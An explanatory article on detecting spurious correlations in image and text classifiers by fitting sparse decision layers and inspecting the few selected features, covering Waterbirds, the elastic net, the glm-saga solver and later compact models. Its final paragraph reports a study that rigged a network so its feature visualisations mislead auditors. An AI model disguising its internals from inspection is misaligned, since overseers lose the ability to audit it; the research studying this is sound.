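# Finding spurious correlations in trained models by inspecting a small set of learned features

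## What is a spurious correlation, and why look for it among a few learned features?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by animal or comments into toxic and harmless. In modern machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The network can learn any pattern in those examples that improves the match, including patterns that have little to do with the label. For example, photographs mostly show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a network can tell the two apart fairly well by the colour of the ground. A network that does this will mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

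A *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. It becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model uses it to make predictions. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in the same way. A *core feature* is part of what the label means, as beak shape is for a bird. The annotators for *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of the visual features behind image classifiers' decisions, used nearly the same definitions, in which a core attribute is always part of the object, while a spurious one tends to appear alongside it, like the flowers around an insect.

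Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a correlation with no causal link between the two variables, but machine learning researchers mostly do not. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) sorted 287 papers by their reason for treating a correlation as spurious, and only 12 gave a causal one. The most common reason was that the correlation failed to hold on new data (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104). Bell and Wang object that somebody has to decide what is relevant. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a fish, and many of its pictures show an angler holding one up. The angler counts as spurious only because there is a class for the fish and none for the person. This seems right, and it limits any detection method, which can find the cues a model responds to but still needs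 a person to decide which of them belong to the label.

The idea also has a version in probabilities. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the input $x$ into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$ such that, for label $y$,

$$p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

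Gulls have the same beaks wherever they are photographed, but the background can change. People still have to use their judgement, but now they use it to choose the test data.

### The Waterbirds dataset

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a widely used test case made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The background is either water or forest, so each image belongs to one of four groups, depending on its label and background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on forest, with the remaining 5% of each on the other background.

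| Group | Training images | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |

The counts, as *ExMap* (2024) lists them, add up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues report, and both of the small groups come to 5% of their class. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, attach the same four numbers to the groups in reverse order. That must be a slip, since Sagawa and colleagues give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56.)

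The rule in the last column ignores the bird altogether: water means waterbird, land means landbird. Over the whole training set it scores

$$\frac{3498 + 1057}{4795} = \frac{4555}{4795} \approx 95.0\%.$$

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handles worst, and for this rule it is 0%.

Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, the usual way, by minimising the average error. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the background rule would score.

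Average accuracy can hide a failure this large because the small groups count for so little. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so if the test images come in the same proportions, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses only 1.2 points. The proportions usually do match, because developers tend to test on a random part of the data they collected, which contains the same correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give this as a reason why average accuracy overestimates how well a model will generalise. The Waterbirds test set is an exception. Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds to have enough of the rare combinations to measure, then weighted the average back to the training proportions. Their 97.3% is therefore roughly what an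 ordinary test set would have given.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also appears in datasets other than the pasted birds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare, the network's accuracy at judging hair colour was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are correlated with contradiction. Accuracy there was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

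Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own texture and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each of ten fixed image representations. As the match went from chance to perfect, accuracy on images whose digit and texture disagreed fell from 58.9% to 0.5%. Testing only on images with the same correlation as the training data would have hidden this decline, because accuracy on those images rose from 61.7% to 98.7%.

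Worst-group accuracy would expose all of this, but only after someone has thought of the cue and labelled the test images for it. Delzer and Bender found that the need for such labels hinders many methods for correcting shortcuts, because labelling by hand is often infeasible. If nobody suspects a cue, there are no groups to measure accuracy on, which is the main reason to look inside the model.

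### Why training picks up the background

The training objective partly explains why a model learns to rely on the background. Training rewards any rule that lowers the average error, whether or not it uses the background, and the background rule lowers it a lot. But a rule that recognised the bird would lower it further, so the strength of the correlation can't fully explain why the model uses the background.

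Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature: *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data with one core and one shortcut feature, set each property independently, and compared how much trained networks and the statistically optimal classifier relied on the shortcut. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut agreed only 85% of the time but entered the input at 64 times the scale, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

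The same thing happened on images drawn from Waterbirds. Even when the bird was 99% predictive, making the background more predictive reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on mismatched images far more than it would have reduced the optimal classifier's. Accuracy on those images rose when Hermann and colleagues shrank the visible background or removed its colour. Size appears to matter a good deal, since the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird.

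*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyzes the order in which a network learns. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of training that becomes exact for extremely wide networks. The error splits into independent components, and component $i$ shrinks with training time $t$ as $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the component's eigenvalue, so components with large eigenvalues vanish first. Lim and colleagues show that, for linear networks, large clusters of similar examples produce the large eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the examples in these large clusters share the cue. As long as examples within a cluster vary, features tied to the larger clusters also keep more influence on the output after training has converged. In small nonlinear networks on Waterbirds, the components with the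 largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background.

The two accounts differ over linear networks. Hermann and colleagues prove that these networks have no availability bias, but their proof assumes very little variation around each class's average. Lim and colleagues drop that assumption and let the clusters differ in size. In both sets of experiments, the nonlinear networks that people use in practice can rely on a less predictive cue over a more predictive one if it is easier to pick up.

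### Features and the decision layer

A classifier of this kind has two parts, and Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, take advantage of the seam between them. Nearly all of the network is a feature extractor, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h_1(x), \dots, h_d(x)$. Each of these is a *deep feature*. The last step, the *decision layer*, is linear. It computes a score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum,

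$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{cj}\, h_j(x),$$

and the class with the highest score is the prediction. How the extractor arrives at $h_j$ is hard to follow. What happens to $h_j$ afterwards is a multiplication and an addition.

The features that feed a network's final layer are a good place to look for shortcuts because they often include both the spurious cue and the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched images, meaning no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, as expected of a model that relies on the background. When they tested the same network on birds against plain grey, it got 94% right even on the worse of the two classes. The network had therefore learned features of the bird, but the background features outweighed them in the final layer's sum. Pretraining on ImageNet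 may partly explain this result, though Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other data without it.

Finding a shortcut by reading the weights is possible in principle but hard in practice. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 deep features and 1,000 classes, so its decision layer has about two million weights, 2,048 for each class. Reading only the largest weights does not help. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted features in such a layer, accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 58.5%. Discarding only those ten gave 55.2%, so the decision depended on both groups of features. In a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the top five features alone scored 53.1%, barely above chance. Without them the model scored 91.3%, almost the same as with them, so studying those five features would reveal almost nothing about how the model decides.

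The remedy is to replace the decision layer with a *sparse* one, in which most weights are exactly zero. Wong and colleagues fit it with the elastic net, a form of regression that penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero. About 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. In the sparse layer that they went on to examine, the ten largest features gave 69.8% out of a full 72.2%, and everything else together gave 10.8%. Twenty features is also a number that a person can go through one at a time, looking at the images that excite each. (A later variant takes the features from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few learned directions.)

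Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand the result. Online annotators saw five features of an unnamed class with their weights, then picked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This is decent evidence that people can understand the sparse layer. But that layer is a replacement that uses the original network's deep features with different weights, so a shortcut someone finds in it applies to the original only as far as the two agree.

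### Present, encoded and used

"The model has a background problem" can mean at least three things. The background may be correlated with the label in the data. The model may *encode* the background, meaning it can be recovered from the activations. Or the model may *use* the background, meaning the prediction changes when the background does. These claims need different evidence and are easy to confuse.

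The counts in the table of Waterbirds groups are enough to establish the correlation in the data, but they don't show what a given model will do, because they are the same whichever model is trained. In another digit experiment, Park and colleagues trained two small networks on images whose textures always matched the digit. On images where texture and digit disagreed, the convolutional network got 3.2% right and the attention-based one 48.0%. Barsbey and colleagues changed only the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, and found that larger steps moved networks towards the core features. In each experiment, an audit of the dataset would have given the same result for every network.

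The standard evidence that a network encodes a cue is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read the cue off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, adds that the probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the property in question. Kirichenko and colleagues found a clear case of networks encoding information they didn't use. They trained networks on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, where both halves always matched the label. When the halves disagreed, the networks followed the digit every time and scored 0% on the worst group. Yet in two of the three versions of the task, a simple probe on the same networks' features could classify the bottom picture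 well.

Showing that a model uses a cue requires changing the cue, or the feature, and checking whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes *amnesic probing* as the experiment that made explicit the distinction between information a probe can find and information the model uses. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the information that a probe found and measure the model's behaviour without it. The probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the removal matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects, which it tests by copying activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers,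 a swap changed the answer although probes found little there, so a search that relied on probes alone would have identified the wrong layer.

In a linear decision layer, a feature with weight $w_{cj}$ adds $w_{cj} h_j(x)$ to the score, so we can tell from the weights which features the layer uses, without running an experiment. We still have to find out what each feature represents. A feature that is active on pictures of lakes might respond to water, the colour blue, or ducks, and only ducks would be a core feature for waterbirds.

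## How is a classifier reduced to a few features per class?

Wong and colleagues introduced this approach. They run every training image through the trained network once and record its deep features, then fit the sparse decision layer by regression to predict the label from those features.

Wong and colleagues found that regression works better for the decision layer than *pruning*, in which engineers shrink a network, as they often do, by deleting weights that seem to matter little. Regression does better because statisticians have studied sparse linear models for decades and can guarantee good solutions. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

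### The elastic net

Suppose first that the target is a single number per image. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each of the $N$ training images and a column for each deep feature, and let $y$ list the targets. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed a penalty that mixes two older ones. In the form that Wong and colleagues use, the elastic net finds the weights $\beta$ and the intercept $\beta_0$ that solve

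$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term is half the average squared error. In the brackets, $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and $\alpha$ sets the mix of the two sums. The penalty uses only the absolute values when $\alpha = 1$, which gives the *lasso*, and only the squares when $\alpha = 0$, which gives *ridge regression*. Wong and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.99 when they timed their solver, so their elastic net is very nearly a lasso.

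For classification, each class gets its own list of weights, and a loss on the predicted class probabilities replaces the squared error. The penalty stays the same.

The features first need rescaling to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Otherwise, a feature with small values would need a larger weight to have the same effect, and would be penalized more just because of its scale.

The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it does little to remove a tiny weight. The absolute penalty can set weights to exactly zero because its slope stays at $\lambda\alpha$ however small the weight is. A feature therefore gets a non-zero weight only if moving the weight away from zero lowers the error faster than $\lambda\alpha$.

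This also fixes the highest value of $\lambda$ worth trying. When all the weights are zero, the error falls fastest along the feature that correlates most with the target. The penalty outweighs even that feature once $\lambda$ reaches

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\max_j \frac{\lvert X_j^\top y\rvert}{N}.$$

Here $X_j$ is the column of $X$ that holds feature $j$. If the target is also standardised, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest absolute correlation between a feature and the target, divided by $\alpha$. At $\lambda_{\max}$ and above, the model has only an intercept, so it makes the same prediction for every image.

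### The regularisation path

Wong and colleagues fit the layer at 100 values of $\lambda$ because they can't know in advance which one will make it both readable and accurate. The values decrease from $\lambda_{\max}$ to a thousandth of it in equal logarithmic steps, each about 7% smaller than the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution (a *warm start*), which is usually close to the new one because $\lambda$ has barely changed. The resulting regularisation path runs from a model with no features to one that uses nearly all of them.

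To pick one model, they set aside 10% of the training images before fitting and measure the accuracy of all 100 models on them. They keep the sparsest model whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. They describe the 5% as illustrative, and it is worth varying when looking for shortcuts, because a tighter limit leaves more features to read, while a looser one may drop a cue that the original network uses slightly.

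The path also roughly ranks the features, because they enter it one after another as $\lambda$ falls. In the sample classes that Wong and colleagues plotted, the features that entered early seemed closer in meaning to the object. If this holds more widely, it is a reason to look past the first few features, because background features might enter later.

### The glm-saga solver

Fitting 100 models on more than a million images takes a lot of computation. The standard program, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time and can't easily spread the work over a graphics processor. The optimisers in deep learning libraries can use a graphics processor, but they handle the absolute value's kink at zero badly. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such an optimiser took about four hours to fit a single value of $\lambda$. Their own solver, *glm-saga*, fits the whole path on the same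 problem in about half an hour.

Glm-saga works through the training images in small batches. For image $i$, with features $x_i$, it computes the residual

$$a_i = x_i^\top\beta + \beta_0 - y_i,$$

which is how far the current prediction is from the target. The gradient of that image's error, meaning the direction in which the weights would increase it fastest, is $a_i x_i$.

The solver is one of a family of methods that store the last gradient of every training example. For ImageNet, these gradients would take up 1.28 million images times 2,048 features times 1,000 classes, or about 2.6 trillion numbers. But the features $x_i$ never change during the fit, so the solver can store only the residual and multiply it by $x_i$ to recover the gradient. This takes one number per image and class, or about 1.3 billion numbers, which fit in the memory of a graphics card.

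The stored residuals make each step less noisy. Let $g$ be the average gradient over the batch at the current weights, $g'$ the average over the same batch from the stored residuals, and $\bar g$ the average stored gradient over the whole training set. The step, with step size $\gamma$, is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - \gamma\,(g - g' + \bar g).$$

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent would use $g$ alone, which varies with the images in the batch. Because $g'$ comes from the same images, subtracting it cancels most of that variation, and adding $\bar g$ restores the overall direction. As the weights settle, $g$ and $g'$ become almost equal and the noise disappears. The step size can then stay fixed, whereas the usual optimisers have to lower it gradually to converge. After the step, the solver stores the new residuals and updates $\bar g$.

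A shrinkage step then applies the penalty to each weight:

$$\beta_j \leftarrow \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j)\,\max\left(|\beta_j| - \gamma\lambda\alpha,\; 0\right)}{1 + \gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)}.$$

(The version printed in the paper is missing a minus sign in its condition for negative weights.) With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, the amount subtracted is about 0.02. A weight of 0.300 becomes 0.280, and a weight of 0.015 becomes exactly zero and stays there unless a later gradient step moves it by more than 0.02. This step doesn't change the intercept, which isn't penalized.

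Storing only residuals requires applying the squared penalty in the shrinkage step, so the known proof of fast convergence no longer strictly applies to the solver. Wong and colleagues report that it still converges well in practice. They stop the solver when the weights change by less than 0.0001 in a step or, on ImageNet, when the training loss has not improved for five passes through the data.

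They timed both programs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the 2,048 deep features of a ResNet-50. The times are in minutes for a full path of 100 values.

| Training examples | glmnet | glm-saga |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

Glmnet ran on a six-core processor and glm-saga on a graphics card, so the comparison reflects differences in both hardware and algorithm, though using a graphics card is a large part of glm-saga's purpose. Glmnet is still the better choice for small problems. Glm-saga took about six hours to compute the full regularization path on ImageNet.

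### What sparsity costs in accuracy

The next table gives the accuracy of the original, dense layer and of the sparse layer selected by the 5% rule, both with all their features and with only the $k$ features with the largest weights. The first two rows are image tasks (Places-10 contains ten kinds of scene). The others use BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews and online comments.

| Task | $k$ | Dense, all | Dense, top $k$ | Sparse, all | Sparse, top $k$ |
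|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.30% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 77.40% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 91.51% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33% | 55.35% | 82.47% | 82.33% |
| Insulting comments | 5 | 72.72% | 50.00% | 77.14% | 75.80% |

The sparse layer lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 5.9 points on Places-10, but raises it by 4.4 points on insult detection. For film reviews, its five largest features account for all of its accuracy.

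The top-$k$ test may make the dense layer look worse than it is, because Wong and colleagues don't refit the intercept after cutting the features. The comment tests contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments, so a score of exactly 50.00% probably means that the cut-down model gave every comment the same answer. Deleting hundreds of terms can cause this by shifting all the scores to one side of the threshold, even if the remaining features carry plenty of information. In three of the twelve comment classifiers, the top five features of the sparse layer also scored exactly 50.00%, although the full sparse layers scored between 67% and 72%. Anyone who plans to read only five features should therefore check that those five are enough for their classifier.

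On Places-10, the dense layer scored 83.6% with only its ten largest features and 81.2% with only the remaining 2,038. Either set is nearly sufficient, so the features must repeat much of the same information. When features overlap this much, a sparse layer can leave out many of them and stay accurate, but the omitted features may include a shortcut.

### How a background feature can drop out

A small example with the lasso ($\alpha = 1$) shows the problem. Suppose a bird classifier has two deep features, one that responds to the beak (the core feature) and one that responds to the background. Both features and the label are standardised. The core feature has a correlation of 0.80 with the label, the background feature has a correlation of 0.85 with the label, and the two features have a correlation of 0.70 with each other.

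A feature's remainder is its correlation with the label minus the part that the current weights already account for. A feature's weight stays at zero as long as its remainder is below $\lambda$, and a feature with a positive weight has a remainder of exactly $\lambda$.

The path starts at $\lambda_{\max} = 0.85$. Just below that, only the background enters, with weight $0.85 - \lambda$. Since the features overlap, this weight also accounts for some of the core feature's correlation with the label. The core feature enters when its own remainder reaches $\lambda$:

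$$0.80 - 0.70\,(0.85 - \lambda) = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{0.205}{0.30} \approx 0.683.$$

So for any $\lambda$ between 0.683 and 0.85, the layer contains only the background. Below 0.683 both features are in. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the two conditions are

$$\beta_{\text{core}} + 0.70\,\beta_{\text{bg}} = 0.60, \qquad 0.70\,\beta_{\text{core}} + \beta_{\text{bg}} = 0.65,$$

which give weights of about 0.28 for the core feature and 0.45 for the background.

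| $\lambda$ | Weight of the core feature (0.80) | Weight of the background (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The fit without a penalty gives the core feature a weight of 0.40, so the layer at $\lambda = 0.70$ overstates the problem when it makes it look as if the classifier ignores the bird.

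If we swap the two correlations, so that the core feature has 0.85 and the background 0.80, the weights in the table swap too. At $\lambda = 0.70$ the layer contains only the beak and looks sound, but the unpenalised fit still gives the background a weight of 0.40. This mistake is worse for anyone looking for spurious correlations, because the sparse layer contains no sign that the background is missing.

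The gap widens as the two features become more alike. If their correlation were 0.90 instead of 0.70, the background feature would stay out of the classifier until $\lambda$ fell to 0.35. A strong spurious correlation makes the features alike almost by definition. In the Waterbirds training set, the group counts give a correlation of 0.87 between bird type and background type, so a feature that tracks one will closely resemble a feature that tracks the other.

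Given a group of related variables, the lasso tends to select one and ignore the rest, a well-known limitation that Zou listed in a talk on the elastic net. The elastic net's squared penalty is meant to soften this. Suppose two identical features share a total weight $w$. The sum of absolute weights is $w$ however they divide it, so the lasso penalty is the same for every split. The sum of squares is $w^2$ if one feature has all the weight and only $w^2/2$ if they split it evenly, so the elastic net splits it evenly. Zou and Hastie call this the grouping effect, in which strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together.

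How much this helps depends on $\alpha$. In the swapped example, the background enters the lasso model when $\lambda$ falls to 80% of its maximum. It enters at 90% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and at 81% with $\alpha = 0.99$, which is hardly different from the lasso. Wong and colleagues write that highly correlated features become non-zero at the same time along the path, but at their setting that seems true only of near-duplicates. A lower $\alpha$ would keep more of the dropped cues but leave more features to read.

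### A new model on the same features

The sparse layer can also differ from the original because the regression fits it to predict the labels, with an objective that doesn't include the original decision layer. Two layers can reach similar accuracy on the same features with quite different weights, especially when the features are as redundant as those of Places-10.

Wong and colleagues tested one finding on both the sparse and original versions of a comment classifier. In the sparse layer, words for identity groups appeared to count as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had classified correctly led it to classify them as harmless 74.4% of the time. The original network classified the same edited comments as harmless 62.2% of the time, so the finding carried over, but the sparse version's rate overstated the original's.

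Any cue that appears in the sparse layer therefore needs a test on the original network. It makes sense to also test cues that are missing from the sparse layer but closely correlated with a selected feature in the training data, since the penalty could have removed them.

### Concept bottleneck models

Other researchers soon used the solver for models designed from the start to be readable. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "red beak" or "webbed feet", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extracted concepts from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, named them with a language model, and fitted the final layer with glm-saga at $\alpha = 0.99$.

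They chose $\lambda$ to fix how many concepts an explanation may contain, whereas Wong and colleagues limited the loss in accuracy. They measured explanation size as the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class's score, where a concept's contribution is its value times its weight. Counting non-zero weights would be simpler, but it restricts tasks with few classes too much. With three classes and five weights each, the whole model could use at most 15 concepts, even if the images within a class varied a lot. With an average of five contributing concepts, their ImageNet model reached 72.18% accuracy, compared with 76.15% for the original network and 62.20% for an older concept bottleneck model at the same sparsity.

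A short list of concepts can still mislead. De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier model that was trained with each concept marked as present only in images of the classes it belonged to. With one or two concepts per prediction, the model nearly matched the original network. It did just as well when they replaced the concepts with random words, so the "concepts" were class labels under other names. They also point out that the step from image to concept is still a black box, and that no systematic method can tell whether a model has learned a concept through a spurious correlation. For example, a bird classifier might correctly use "webbed feet" in its final layer, while the part of the network that is supposed to detect webbed feet responds to water.

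### Five features per class

About 20 features per class is still a lot to inspect when a model has 1,000 classes. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) reduces this to five per class, drawn from 50 in total, and keeps 97% to 100% of the original accuracy on four datasets. It uses glm-saga to choose the features and connect them to classes. Unlike the method of Wong and colleagues, it then retrains the feature extractor with those connections fixed, so that the features adapt to the sparse layer.

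In Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, the same group replaced glm-saga with an exact search.

The search picks 50 of the 2,048 deep features and assigns exactly five to each class, with every weight set to either one or zero. It maximizes the correlation between features and their classes while penalizing similarity between the chosen features. The extractor then goes through the same kind of retraining.

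The table compares these layers on a ResNet-50. The dense model scores 76.1%, rather than the 74.0% that Wong and colleagues had, because it comes from a different training run. The last column shows results on TravelingBirds, a set of bird photographs in which each species has its own kind of scenery during training and random scenery in the test, so a model that relies on the background does badly.

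| Decision layer | Features per class | Features in total, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% | 33.8% |
| glm-saga, extractor unchanged | 5 | 1,627 | 58.0% | 35.6% |
| *Take 5* model, extractor retrained | 5 | 50 | 72.7% | 62.6% |
| QPM, extractor retrained | 5 | 50 | 74.2% | 64.7% |

With five features per class, the method of Wong and colleagues loses 18 points of accuracy on ImageNet, and retraining the feature extractor recovers most of the loss. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) later reached 75.3% with the same number of features, less than a point below the dense model.

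The retrained models are less suitable, however, for finding shortcuts in an existing network. In the last column, the glm-saga layer does about as badly as the dense one when the scenery changes, which suggests that it has the same reliance on the background. The retrained models do far better, so they rely on the background much less than the original does, or not at all. That is good in a model someone intends to use, but inspecting a retrained model's five features per class would give too favourable a picture of the original network. The penalty on similar features adds to this problem, since it tends to exclude a background feature that rises and falls with the same species as a beak feature.

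In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) freeze DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network, and train a small adapter between it and the compact layer. The resulting classifier is more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's output. But the 50 features come from the adapter, so they too are new, and a plain classifier on DINOv2 may not use a shortcut found among them.

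Very low feature counts can also be a bad sign. The *QPM* experiments did not use a newer set of ResNet-50 weights because many of its deep features already respond to a single class. With those weights, glm-saga reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet using an average of 1.1 features per class. A layer this sparse is nearly useless for finding spurious correlations. If the only feature for "tench" responds to photographs of tench, the layer's weights don't show whether it responds to the fish or to the angler holding it.

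A feature that several classes share may instead respond to several unrelated things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained a compact model on a mixture of bird and car photographs and found features that responded to both. They grouped the images that activated each feature by which units inside the network were active, and this separated the birds from the cars perfectly without bird or car labels. Their compact models trained on ordinary datasets, including ImageNet, also had mixed features. A reader may therefore have more than five patterns to identify for a class with five features.

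## How does a person find out what a selected feature responds to?

A deep feature has no name to indicate what it responds to. The simplest way to find out is to run many images through the network, sort them by the feature's value and look at the images with the highest values. If the top ten show ten kinds of bird, all in front of water, the feature is probably related to water.

Looking at the images with the highest feature values works badly when they all belong to one class. Ten photographs of gulls share white feathers, a yellow beak, the sky and the sea, and any of these might raise the feature's value. In their annotation study on ImageNet, Wong and colleagues therefore showed people the images with the highest values from two classes that share a feature. If a gull feature is also high for sailing boats, it can't be responding only to beaks. This comparison doesn't help with features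 that respond to a single class.

The top images also depend on which collection is searched. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, looked for latents (entries in a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary) that respond to particular countries. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, they found one that was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana beach, but not on images of Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A latent in DINOv2 was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so they concluded that it does not reliably detect Brazil. Someone who had tried only Brazilian pictures would have given it the wrong name. A collection with few pictures of Brazil can lead to the opposite mistake,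 because other images may rank highest even for a feature that does detect Brazil.

Looking only at the images with the highest values leaves out most of the feature's range. The decision layer multiplies medium values by the same weight as high ones, so a cue that raises the feature moderately on thousands of images can matter more than whatever produces the ten highest values. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a method that divides a neuron's range into five parts and explains each part separately.

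### LIME on a feature

LIME is a tool for explaining a single prediction. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of patches, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches were visible. Wong and colleagues put a deep feature in place of the output. For feature $j$ the fit is

$$h_j(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k,$$

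where $z_k$ is 1 if patch $k$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The patches with the largest weights are the ones that raise the feature most. Wong and colleagues ran this on the images where the feature was highest or lowest. Their figures use one image per feature, though they found that additional images gave similar patches.

LIME narrows down where the cue is, but a patch can still contain several cues. If the highlighted patch is blue water, the feature might respond to the colour, the ripples or the horizon. The linear fit also assumes that patches contribute separately, so if a feature needs a bird and water together, both patches get some weight, just as they would if either were enough.

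### Synthesised images

*Feature visualisation* creates an image instead of choosing an existing one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the feature's value. Background such as the sky behind a gull appears in the image only if it also raises that value.

For ordinary networks, the plain version of this procedure produces fine, high-frequency patterns that people can't interpret, possibly because these networks rely partly on patterns that people can't perceive. Wong and colleagues therefore used a software library that penalises high-frequency patterns when they visualised features of ordinary networks. The examples in their main text come from *adversarially trained* networks, which have learned from images altered slightly to fool them. For these networks, the plain procedure already produces recognisable shapes and textures.

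A visualisation can show a recognisable object and still misrepresent what the feature responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images and switches the unit's behaviour accordingly. When they altered the visualisations of the whole last layer this way, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such a mechanism is very unlikely to arise by accident, but a developer could use it to mislead an outside auditor.

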